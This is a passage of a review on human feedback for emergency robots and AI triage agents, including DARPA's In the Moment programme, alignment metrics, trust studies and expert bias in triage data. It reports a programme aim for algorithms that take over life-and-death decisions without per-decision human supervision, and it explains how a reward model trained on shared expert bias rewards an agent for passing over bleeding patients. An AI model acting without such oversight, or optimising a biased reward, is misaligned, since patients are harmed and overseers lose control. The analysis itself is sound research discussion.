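A medic treating a casualty beside a search robot is more like the crate sorters than GUIDE's raters, because continuous rating would take one hand and most of the medic's attention. Prompts for feedback could also do harm. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which interruptions in the middle of a computer task led to more errors, slower work and more anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks.

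Waiting for a break also has a drawback, because the person then has to remember what happened. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes this trade-off for household robots, which can ask about an object while someone is using it or save their questions for later. In an emergency, the robot could help the medic remember by recording the few seconds around each close pass and showing them after the casualty has left.

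Another option is to ask only when the answer is likely to help. The agent in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests feedback when its learning stalls or gets worse. It can ask a limited number of questions and must wait between them. The researchers used a simulated human, who was always available. A version for responders would also need to detect when the person is free, because they may be busy stopping a bleed.

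The DLR results support letting responders object whenever they want, by a method that takes almost no effort, such as saying a word. The program should record the time of each objection, since the responder may not be able to explain it until later. It should not count silence as approval, since a medic may just be busy with a casualty.

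## Mass-casualty triage: matching an agent to a medic's priorities

A medic who is too busy to give feedback during an emergency can give it beforehand by answering questions about imaginary casualties. In the Moment, a research programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), uses such answers to set up agents for triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. The programme deals with decisions on which qualified medics disagree.

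Most of the programme's agents are language models. Researchers steer them with written instructions and examples instead of reinforcement learning, which requires much less expert input. The models can already interpret a description of an injury and have a good deal of medical knowledge, so nobody has to teach them triage from scratch. Researchers only need the medic's answers to set a few numbers, such as how strongly the medic prefers to stay with a current patient. To match an agent to another medic, they change those numbers or a paragraph of instructions.

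### Decisions without an agreed answer

When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it said that two experienced military leaders may make different decisions in the same situation. Hospital doctors differ too. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians based triage decisions on criteria that included official checklists, patients' frailty, free beds and ventilators, the greatest overall benefit, urgency and personal experience.

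If experts disagree, researchers can't grade an agent against a correct answer. The DARPA program In the Moment instead measures how closely the agent's choices match a particular person's, and whether the match makes people trust the agent. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm.

According to Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, the programme aims for algorithms that can not only advise on such decisions but take them over, without a person supervising each one. They argue that some decisions must be made within seconds, so waiting for human approval would cause unacceptable delays.

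DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) describes plans for a first phase on triage in small military units and a second on mass-casualty events. Kitware, a software company that builds some of the agents, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025 and also extends the work to cybersecurity.

### From interviews to a medic's profile

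Researchers first interview triage experts about how they reach decisions. They use these interviews and earlier psychological research to list *attributes*, the tendencies that lead qualified people to choose differently. They then write scenarios that force a trade-off on one attribute at a time, and set the agent to match the medic's answers.

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe one attribute as the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives. A medic who scores high might treat several moderately injured people before one who is severely wounded, while one who scores low might treat the severely wounded person first, even if fewer people survive.

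A single answer is weak evidence of a medic's priorities, because the medic may have had some other reason for it. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario. At a minute per question, that would take the medic less than an hour. Their experiments used far fewer questions, about 12 per attribute in one study and 6 in the next.

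To get more information from so few answers, they describe each medic by a curve instead of a single score. The method, *kernel density estimation*, replaces each answer with a small bump centred on its value and adds up the bumps. A medic who always answers near the middle and one who switches between extremes can have the same average but very different curves.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* then measures how far the medic's curve $P$ is from the agent's curve $Q$:

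$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

$M$ is the average of the two curves. The divergence is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the medic favours the larger group of patients 80% of the time. An agent that does so 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.03, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.28. Small differences therefore produce disproportionately low divergences.

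In an early test that used single scores instead of curves, agents designed to match a target perfectly received alignment scores of only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. Curves spread the scores over a wider range, which made it easier to tell a good match from a poor one.

### The triage dataset and its voting method

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published 62 triage scenarios for testing such agents. Each scenario concerns one of six attributes:

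| Attribute | What a person with a high score tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Ignore patients' identity, group and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer a predictable outcome to a better average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who are blameless or were helping others | 12 |
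| Utilitarianism | Do the most good for the group as a whole | 21 |

Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. Each writer labelled the possible answers to their own scenarios as high or low on the attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. An agent's accuracy on this dataset is therefore the share of its choices that fit the requested attribute, whether or not those choices are medically sound.

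In one scenario, a rural ambulance technician responds to a shooting at a shop. The technician has loaded a wounded person into the ambulance, which has room for one patient, when a colleague reports that someone inside is in equally serious condition. The police say the patient in the ambulance is a robber who shot the other person, the shop's clerk. The technician must either leave with the robber or unload the robber and take the clerk. Leaving with the robber counts as high on continuing care.

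To set the agent to "high", Hu and colleagues gave the language model a paragraph that defines continuing care and told it to favour current patients. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they asked it five times. They also asked it five times with the opposite instruction and counted those answers as votes *against* a choice. If all votes have equal weight, the score of choice $c$ is

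$$\text{score}(c) = n_{\text{target}}(c) - n_{\text{opposite}}(c)$$

where each $n$ is the number of times the model chose $c$ under that instruction. Suppose the model leans towards the victim of the crime. Told to favour current patients, it picks the robber twice and the clerk three times. With the opposite instruction, it picks the clerk all five times. A simple majority of the first five answers would send the clerk to hospital. After subtraction, the robber scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the clerk 3 − 5 = −2, so the agent keeps the robber. The subtraction cancels the part of the model's leaning that appears under both instructions.

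The best model tested, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, made the high choice 49.4% of the time without instructions. With instructions, it matched high targets in 79.6% of cases and low targets in 76.1%. Voting raised these figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. The improvement came from the votes against a choice, because five answers to the target instruction alone did no better than one. Falcon, a smaller model, stayed below 50% for both targets even with voting.

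Subtraction can also make the agent reject an option that the model prefers under both instructions, a risk that the test can't reveal. Suppose the model picks the robber all five times when told to favour current patients, and four times out of five when told the opposite. If the target is low, the clerk scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the robber 4 − 5 = −1, so the agent chooses the clerk although nine of the ten answers favoured the robber. When there are two options, subtraction always turns the same ten answers into opposite decisions for high and low targets, unless the scores tie. That helps in a dataset where the correct answers for high and low are opposites by design. In a real emergency, nine answers out of ten might agree because one patient is about to die, and subtraction could still choose the other patient.

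The robber scenario also shows why it takes many questions to measure an attribute. When Hu and colleagues set the model to high continuing care, it kept treating the robber, but its explanation also included a reason about moral desert, that a patient's worth shouldn't be judged by past actions. A medic could make the same choice for either reason, so the choice alone wouldn't show which one applied.

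### ALIGN and later methods

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software for comparing these agents side by side. In its example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. Without a target, the agent treats the thief first for that reason. With a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first and cites that person's "moral merit".

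They tested several models on the 2024 scenarios, once with a high target and once with a low one. An agent that ignores the target gives the same answer both times and is right once, so the baseline for no steering is 50%. The table shows results for two general instruction-following language models and for Kaleido, a specialised model that judges whether an action supports or opposes a given value.

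| Attribute | Decisions tested | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Kaleido-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 6 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Fairness | 12 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Risk aversion | 16 | 56.3% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Continuing care | 24 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Moral desert | 24 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 42 | 64.3% | 73.8% | 83.3% |
| Mean of the six | | 75.0% | 74.1% | 82.6% |

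The largest model tested did no better than the smallest general one, and Kaleido responded to every attribute except fairness. But the samples are so small that one different answer changes the protocol-focus score by 17 percentage points. That score counts as much towards the mean as the utilitarianism score, which is based on seven times as many decisions.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, reported frequent alignment errors in the 62 scenarios, so they revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200, which people then checked. On the new set, when GPT-4o answered directly, it matched 88% of high targets but only 22% of low ones. With a method that lists the relevant facts and weighs them step by step, it matched 90.5% of high targets and 68% of low ones.

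GPT-4o's ordinary training probably explains much of this imbalance. The low-fairness instruction in the 2024 dataset, for example, is for the model to favour friends and people of high status and to let its reasoning reflect its "prejudices". A model trained to treat people equally may not comply. This makes it less accurate at imitating a biased medic, though many patients would prefer that. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones may follow such instructions more reliably, including the harmful ones.

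To reduce the effect of a model's own leanings, *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model only to score each option on each attribute, from 0 to 1, with five scored examples as a guide. A simple calculation then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target.

Suppose the model gives keeping the robber 1.0 for continuing care and 0.1 for moral desert, and gives switching to the clerk 0.1 and 0.9. One medic's profile is 0.8 for continuing care and 0.3 for moral desert. The distance to the robber option is

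$$\sqrt{(0.8-1.0)^2 + (0.3-0.1)^2} \approx 0.28$$

and the distance to the clerk option is 0.92, so the agent keeps the robber. For a medic whose profile is 0.6 and 0.9, the distances are 0.89 and 0.50, and the agent takes the clerk. The model doesn't have to run again for the second medic, and anyone can inspect the scores that led to each decision.

The method's accuracy is still modest. Adams and colleagues tested it on chatbot answers, some labelled for moral values and others for qualities such as helpfulness. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it picked the right answer 58.9% of the time on the moral-values set and 68.4% on the other, compared with 54.8% and 57.2% for instructions alone. Random choice would give about 50%.

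### Whether medics trust an agent that matches them

In the first proper test of trust, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics the decisions of anonymous AI agents, without telling them that the agents were AI. The agents' alignment did not significantly predict trust on either of two attributes, the number of lives saved and patients' later quality of life.

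In the next study, Cohn and colleagues made the scenarios clearer and added a standard score for the severity of each injury. Alignment now predicted trust for the number of lives saved, but not reliably for quality of life. They then recalculated the results after measuring the attributes by comparing each person's answers with those of a reference group. With this measure, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. Because they developed the measure after seeing the weak result, it needed confirmation with other people.

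In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a larger evaluation, for which they recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and most of the rest were nurses, physician assistants, paramedics or emergency medical technicians. The results cover 64 military medical participants.

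The evaluation used four attributes. *Merit focus* is how much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation affects their priority, and *affiliation focus* is how strongly a medic favours members of their own unit. *Personal safety* is how much weight a medic gives to their own safety under threat. *Search or stay* is the tendency to look for more casualties instead of treating the current ones.

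Each participant first answered questions that measured these attributes. They then saw the decisions of an agent set close to their profile, an agent set far from it and an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each. Participants tended to trust better-matched agents more, but the correlation was weak (0.22 when agents were matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they were matched on several).

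At that correlation, alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. If trust and alignment both follow a bell curve, the better-matched of two randomly chosen agent–medic pairs gets the higher trust rating about 57% of the time. The study's design may exaggerate the relationship, because it deliberately included very well and very badly matched agents.

Participants also had to choose which agent they would delegate to, and they picked the matched agent over the baseline 85% of the time. This is compatible with a weak correlation. Some people give everyone high ratings and others give everyone low ones, which makes ratings hard to compare across people. In a forced choice, each person compares two agents, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. A medic who would rate the matched agent 3.1 out of 5 and the baseline 3.0 could choose the matched agent every time.

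The 85% therefore shows which agent medics preferred, but not whether they would let it make a real decision. Kitware's two accounts of the programme don't clearly distinguish preference from delegation. One says the goal of the second phase was to raise the preference for matched agents over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. The other, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), says it was to raise the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount.

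People behave differently when they can keep control. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could delegate fully, check the AI's work or refuse its help. They delegated fully in only 12.2% of 392 trials and chose to check in 58.7%. Even when they reported high trust, they kept some control 79.3% of the time. These were not triage decisions, and a medic with thirty casualties has less time to check. But a triage experiment with the same three options would be much more informative about delegation than one with a choice between two agents.

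### Virtual reality and the British trials

McVay and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether answers to written questions predict what a medic does in a noisy, frightening scene. In the simulation, participants could move around and treat casualties more freely. Participants' earlier answers predicted aspects of their behaviour, including the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. The presentation does not report the sizes of these effects, so it is unclear how well a questionnaire could replace watching the medic work.

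British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. The volunteers included members of 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory, Dstl, explains that the researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The attributes measured were merit, affiliation, the number of lives saved and patients' later quality of life.

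Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" who either shared their priorities or didn't, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Hiding this separates the effect of shared priorities from people's feelings about AI, but medics in service would know they were delegating to an AI. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, so the trials may overestimate how readily medics would delegate in practice. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no results, and none appear to have come out since.

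### Trust and patients' survival

None of these experiments shows that a matched agent saves more lives. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link alignment to clinical usefulness, and the trust studies measured medics' opinions of an agent.

People can trust an AI more when it agrees with them, even if they cannot judge its decision. Smith and colleagues asked 263 civilians with no medical or triage training to assess an AI's triage choices. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Explanations helped most when the AI agreed with the participant, so they seemed to reinforce trust more than create it. Since these participants had no triage expertise, the result suggests that medics also trust an AI that agrees with them partly because they like agreement.

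In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted an AI agent's answer in 49 cases where it was incorrect, a rate of 23.9%. The researchers could count these cases because the questions had known answers. In the Moment deliberately chooses decisions that have no agreed answer, which makes misplaced trust much harder to detect.

Even so, some consequences of such a decision can be measured. Suppose a medic with a strong affiliation focus faces two casualties. A soldier from the medic's own unit has a 95% chance of survival if treated first and 90% if treated second. A stranger has an 80% chance if treated first and 40% if treated second. Treating the soldier first gives 0.95 + 0.40 = 1.35 expected survivors, and treating the stranger first gives 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70. The medic might trust an agent more if it also treated the soldier first, but that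 agent would lose about one more life in every three such incidents than one that treated the stranger first.

Researchers could look for this effect without endangering anyone. Kitware already uses a physiology simulator to generate patients with different injuries and vital signs. Researchers could run matched and unmatched agents on the same simulated patients and count the survivors, which would show whether matching leads to more deaths, and for which attributes.

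*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues more generally that a rational decision to delegate depends not only on shared values but also on how accurate the agent's beliefs are and which actions are available to it. For example, an agent may share a medic's priorities exactly and still misread a pulse. The paper concludes that trusting an agent with whatever problem arises requires near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs.

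### Matching a medic or following a protocol

The programme's case for matching agents to individual medics starts from disagreement among experts. If half of qualified medics would stay with the current patient and half would move on, an agent set to the average represents neither group, and a medic may refuse to use it. Dstl argues that if medics delegated with more confidence, they could triage and treat larger groups more quickly. An explicit setting also has an advantage over a person's unspoken habits because a supervisor can see and change it.

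The argument is weaker for some attributes than for others. Merit focus measures how much a medic judges patients by blame, and affiliation focus measures how much a medic favours their own unit. Most people would call a strong form of either one a bias, and an agent that matches the medic faithfully will reproduce it. Dstl describes affiliation as a preference between patients with comparable injuries, so it would only break ties. But in the ALIGN example, the agent set to high moral desert passed over the patient with the more serious injuries. Cohn and colleagues warn of a similar danger with quality of life, since a medic who gives it great weight may put patients with severe disabilities last.

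When medics share a protocol, a patient's chances depend less on which medic arrives. START, a protocol widely used in the United States, sorts casualties by whether they can walk, how fast they breathe, their circulation and whether they can follow simple commands, as *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness* describes. Medics place each casualty in one of four categories: immediate, delayed, minor or deceased. Blame and unit membership are not among the criteria. The First Geneva Convention likewise allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

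Protocols also help with mistakes that have nothing to do with values. In *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident*, paramedics in a simulation sorted only 58% of casualties correctly without help, as judged by three experienced emergency physicians. Many of them decided on the spot instead of applying the protocol they had learned. Paramedics whose glasses displayed the protocol were markedly more accurate but took almost twice as long. Sorting 30 people takes about 8 minutes at the unaided speed of 16.6 seconds each, so doubling that time would delay treatment for some of them by several minutes. Software might apply the same rules faster. An agent trained on the unaided paramedics' choices would have copied their errors along with their priorities.

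It also matters whose priorities the agent has. DARPA describes matching agents to trusted human decision-makers, and Dstl imagines an experienced medic's principles guiding other practitioners. But the experiments matched each agent to the person judging it. An agent modelled on a respected senior medic could pass on good judgement to a novice, while one modelled on the novice would mostly confirm what the novice already thinks.

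Cohn and colleagues recommend that personal settings add to official doctrine, not override it. For example, a protocol could first sort casualties into categories, and the medic's profile could then guide choices the protocol leaves open, such as which of two "immediate" patients to treat first. The service could leave merit and affiliation out of the profile. The choice between searching and staying suits a personal setting better, because it concerns how the medic works and doesn't favour one kind of patient over another. But if simulations showed that one option saves more lives, the service would have a good reason to put it in the protocol.

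## Triage judgements: learning from experts who disagree or share a bias

Medics may rank the same casualties differently because they have different priorities, and then no record can show who was right. But often they disagree about how ill someone is, and a scan or an operation shows who was right within hours. Mistakes about illness enter an agent's training data along with the medics' expertise. The harm they do depends largely on whether the experts make them independently or share a bias.

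### How well triage staff agree

In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (2026), Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues asked 34 ambulance nurses in one Swedish region to assess 30 written cases. The nurses gave each patient one of four colours, from green (least urgent) to red (most urgent). They had worked on ambulances for almost ten years on average, and all had training in the scale. They all agreed on three cases, but in nine others their answers covered all four colours.

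A standard measure of agreement is *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 and treat anything below 0.67 as poor. The nurses reached 0.60 on the four colours and only 0.47 on the simpler question of whether a patient was urgent (orange or red). If half of all answers were "urgent", an alpha of 0.47 would mean that two nurses disagreed on about 27% of patients.

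The scale lets nurses raise a patient's priority on their own judgement, and at least one nurse did so in 25 of the 30 cases. Excluding those changes barely improved agreement on the colours (0.62), so most of the disagreement arose when the nurses applied the scale itself.

Agreement was somewhat better in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* (2018), where 361 nurses scored between 0.55 and 0.78 on kappa, a similar measure, and more experienced nurses were more reliable. Deshayes and colleagues found no link between a nurse's experience, gender or specialist training and how urgent the nurse rated the cases, although a modest link could easily go undetected in a group of 34.

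Error rates are similar in mass-casualty exercises. In *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (2026), ambulance, police and fire crews sorted 37 simulated casualties in each run. They put 80.3% in the right category, rated 13.1% too urgent (*over-triage*) and 6.2% not urgent enough (*under-triage*).

### Errors in five million hospital visits

Two nurses can agree on a triage level and both be wrong, so it helps to compare their judgements with what the patient turned out to need. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. A patient placed at the middle of the index's five levels counted as under-triaged if they later needed a life-saving intervention, and as over-triaged if they needed no more than one type of test or treatment.

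By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* gives 5% and 35% as the generally accepted limits in routine practice, which makes the Californian figures look acceptable. But the 3.3% is a share of all visits, and most visitors were never in danger. Of the patients who did need critical care, nurses put only 65.9% in the top two levels. An agent trained to match these nurses could therefore agree with them almost perfectly and still miss a third of the sickest patients. (A fifth version of the index came out in 2023, so current performance may differ.)

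Under-triage can delay a patient's care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions. Doctors ordered medication 33.3 minutes later for under-triaged patients with a torn aorta than for correctly triaged ones, and 17.6 minutes later for those with bleeding around the brain. Under-triaged heart-attack patients had no significant delay in getting an ECG, probably because hospitals do one quickly whatever the triage level.

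### Which patients triage underestimates

Triage mistakes can affect some groups of patients more than others. In the Californian data, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and several other factors. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, found a similar pattern in 249,829 visits to seven other departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to receive less urgent scores than White patients, yet doctors then examined them more intensively than White patients with the same main symptoms. This suggests that their triage scores should have been more urgent.

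Severely injured women also seem less likely than men to reach a specialist trauma centre. Ghika-Nanchen, Marzorati and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender bias in major trauma care*, reviewed 74 articles. In one study, 82% of severely injured men reached a specialist centre, compared with 60% of women, but the women were older on average. Another study adjusted for age, other illnesses, and the cause and severity of the injury, and found that women's odds of reaching a trauma centre were still 13% lower. This gap is much smaller, but differences in those factors are less likely to explain it.

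In the Californian study, by contrast, women had a 19% lower risk of under-triage than men. This may be because most of its patients were ill rather than injured, but the way it measured need may also matter. Several trauma studies in the review judged patients by the severity of their injuries, while Sax and colleagues looked mainly at the treatment that staff went on to give. If staff also undertreat women, this measure will underestimate how ill those women were. The trauma review includes an example of such undertreatment. Tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding, works equally well in women and men, but in a British registry women had about a third of men's odds of receiving it before reaching hospital, even after adjustment for their risk of bleeding to death.

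Triage scores can differ between women and men without being wrong. In *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* (2026), an Australian study, 0.9% of women received the most urgent score, compared with 2.1% of men. But among patients who went on to have one of the study's 30-day outcomes, women's and men's scores did not differ significantly. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* (2026) also found no meaningful difference in how long women and men waited for triage, in more than 30,000 visits to a department in Jerusalem.

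### Averaging removes noise but not shared bias

Suppose five experts each misjudge 20% of patients, independently of one another, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong about the same patient:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

So the group misjudges about 6% of patients. With 15 such experts, the figure falls to 0.4%. Errors like these are *noise*, and they cancel out as more answers are added.

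Now suppose that all five experts misjudge the *same* 20% of patients, which is called *shared bias*. Every vote is unanimous, and the majority is wrong about 20% of patients however many such experts join. Measures of agreement can't detect this bias, and they score the biased group higher than the noisy one. If half of the patients are urgent, alpha is 0.36 for the noisy group and a perfect 1 for the biased group.

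Real groups of experts probably both disagree and share a bias. Suppose everyone misjudges the same 10% of patients, and each expert also misjudges one in nine of the rest at random. Each expert then has a 20% error rate. A majority vote of five experts is wrong for about 11% of patients, and adding more experts cannot bring that below 10%.

The difference matters even more once a reward model is trained on the answers. Suppose experts choose which of two casualties to treat first and, with purely random errors, pick the right one 80% of the time in every kind of pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the right choice has a reward about 1.4 higher than the wrong one. An agent that maximises this reward always chooses the better option, so it can outperform each of the experts.

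Suppose the experts share a bias. In 20% of the pairs, one patient is quiet but bleeding internally, the other is screaming with a broken leg, and every expert chooses the one who is screaming. The reward model learns to recognise the quiet patients from their pulse and blood pressure, and it gives a higher reward for passing them over. Because no expert ever chose differently, training keeps widening the difference between the two rewards. The agent then practises until it passes over such patients every time, and it earns a high reward for repeating the experts' mistake.

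Researchers often test a reward model on expert answers that they kept out of training. The biased model predicts nearly all of these answers, while the noisy one predicts only about 80%, so the biased model scores higher even though it leaves bleeding people untreated.

### Estimating agreement from one opinion per patient

Hospitals have records of millions of triage decisions, but usually only one nurse assessed each patient, so there is no majority vote to take. Hospitals also record outcomes, such as whether the patient was admitted, but these are an incomplete measure of urgency. A patient in severe pain may need quick treatment and still go home the same day.

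In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) present a method that learns from experts' decisions where the experts would probably all agree, and from outcomes everywhere else. They used it to train classifiers that predict whether a case needs priority, but the same labels could supply the reward for an agent.

To estimate agreement, De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the expert's decision from the patient's details. If the model gives a 97% probability of "urgent", and its probabilities are accurate, then experts have called nearly all such patients urgent. The method uses only cases where the prediction is within 5 percentage points of certainty. A less certain prediction could mean that experts disagree or that the model is poor at predicting them, so the researchers draw no conclusion from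 it.

A confident prediction can still mislead if experts don't see a random mix of patients. Suppose one nurse works every night shift and sends all the drunk patients to the waiting room. The model will predict that decision confidently because it has learned that nurse's habit. To catch this, the method estimates how much the prediction depends on each expert.

The direct way would be to give one nurse's cases slightly more weight, retrain the model, see how the prediction changes, and repeat this for every nurse. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. For expert $h$, who assessed $n_h$ patients, the influence on the prediction for patient $x$ is

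$$I_h(x) = -\frac{1}{n_h}\,\nabla P(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in h} \nabla L_i$$

The sum on the right is the direction in which the nurse's cases pull the model's weights. $H$ measures how firmly all the cases together hold those weights in place, so multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the weights would move. $\nabla P(x)$ converts that movement into a change in the prediction for this patient. Dividing by $n_h$ keeps nurses from dominating just because they have many patients.

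The method then ranks the experts from most to least influential and averages their ranks, weighted by influence. With four experts whose influences are 8, 1, 1 and 0, the average is (1×8 + 2×1 + 3×1) / 10 = 1.3, which shows that one person dominates. If all four have equal influence, the average is 2.5. The method counts a case as agreement if this average is high enough and nearly all the influence pushes towards the predicted decision. It also counts a case as agreement if no expert has noticeable influence, since changing the experts' weights would then not change the prediction.

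The training label is the expert's decision for cases that pass and the recorded outcome for the others. A new model then trains on the mixed labels.

### Twenty simulated triage experts

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on real vital signs from an emergency department, but they simulated the decisions, the outcomes and the 20 experts. In their simulation, patients need priority if they will be admitted to hospital, are over 65, or report severe pain. The experts almost always recognise the older patients and those in pain, but they are bad at recognising younger patients who have no pain and will need admission.

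The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so random ranking would score 0.5. A model trained only on admissions scored 0.796, because it missed many patients who needed help but not admission. Models trained only on the experts' decisions scored between 0.425 and 0.547. Models trained on mixed labels scored about 0.86 in every version, even when the experts missed 70% to 100% of the younger patients.

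De-Arteaga and colleagues then made some or all of the experts biased against women:

| What the experts do | Admissions only | Experts' decisions only | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them turn down every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn down 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all down | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
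| All of them turn down every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The mixed labels still work well in the first three rows, because the method finds too little agreement to rely on the experts' decisions about women. An 80% rejection rate is not close enough to certainty, and the influence check is designed to detect a single expert who sees almost all the women. In the last row, all the experts share the bias, so the method treats it as expertise, replaces accurate outcomes with biased decisions, and does far worse than if it had ignored the experts.

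The differences recorded in real triage are much smaller than in that last row. Most would fall below the threshold, unless they are concentrated in a narrow group of patients whom nearly everyone misjudges. But a strict threshold also discards a lot of expertise. The Swedish nurses agreed at least 95% of the time on only three of their 30 cases. More cases might qualify if the nurses chose between "urgent" and "not urgent" instead of among four colours, though their low alpha on that question suggests not many.

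### Learning from people who intervene at inconsistent times

A person supervising a learning robot adds a kind of noise that fixed records of past decisions don't, because they don't always intervene at the same moment. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of failing robots five times each and mark when they would intervene. Even when the same operator watched the same video, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

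The GAINS method gives the robot +10 for finishing a task and −1 for the step just before a person takes over, without trying to identify which interventions were late or unnecessary. It estimates the whole range of possible returns for each action, divided into *quantiles* from worst to best, whereas most reinforcement learning methods estimate the average.

Suppose a robot can push a box gently or quickly. The gentle push always returns 4.5. The quick push returns 10 if the operator lets it continue and −1 if the operator stops it, and each happens half the time. Both pushes average 4.5, so an ordinary method can't choose between them. When GAINS explores, it draws several possible actions and compares the averages of their lower quantiles. If it uses the worst 70% of outcomes, the gentle push still scores 4.5 but the quick one scores 2.1, so the robot pushes gently. The method also discards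 the highest estimates during training, because robots trained this way tend to overestimate returns and go back to situations that people have repeatedly corrected.

All the tests involved robot arms handling objects, not emergencies. On a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues report as 44% to 75% higher than four other methods (probably in percentage points). It also had a clear lead in straightening a rope, but a method that partly copies the corrections did about as well on two easier tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet. Two real robots, one picking up a spoon and one inserting a USB plug, passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes of training.

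In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but trained programs carried out the corrections. For the boxes and the rope, the two tasks where GAINS won clearly, those programs had learned with GAINS, so their corrections might suit a GAINS learner better than its rivals. The real-robot results don't have this problem, because people controlled the robots during the corrections.

GAINS deals with noise, but it could make a shared bias worse. If every operator stops a search robot whenever it enters a dark stairwell, the returns for entering are consistently low, and there is no inconsistency to model. A robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes would learn to avoid dark stairwells even more strongly than one that uses averages.

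### A disaster agent that outscored people

One way to avoid human noise and bias may be to leave people out. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) compared a reinforcement learning agent with 61 people who had experience of disasters. Each scenario had five steps, in which the player judged whether a social media post was relevant to a disaster, what humanitarian need it showed, and how bad the damage was in a photo from the ground, a satellite image and a drone image. The player earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for asking for another example.

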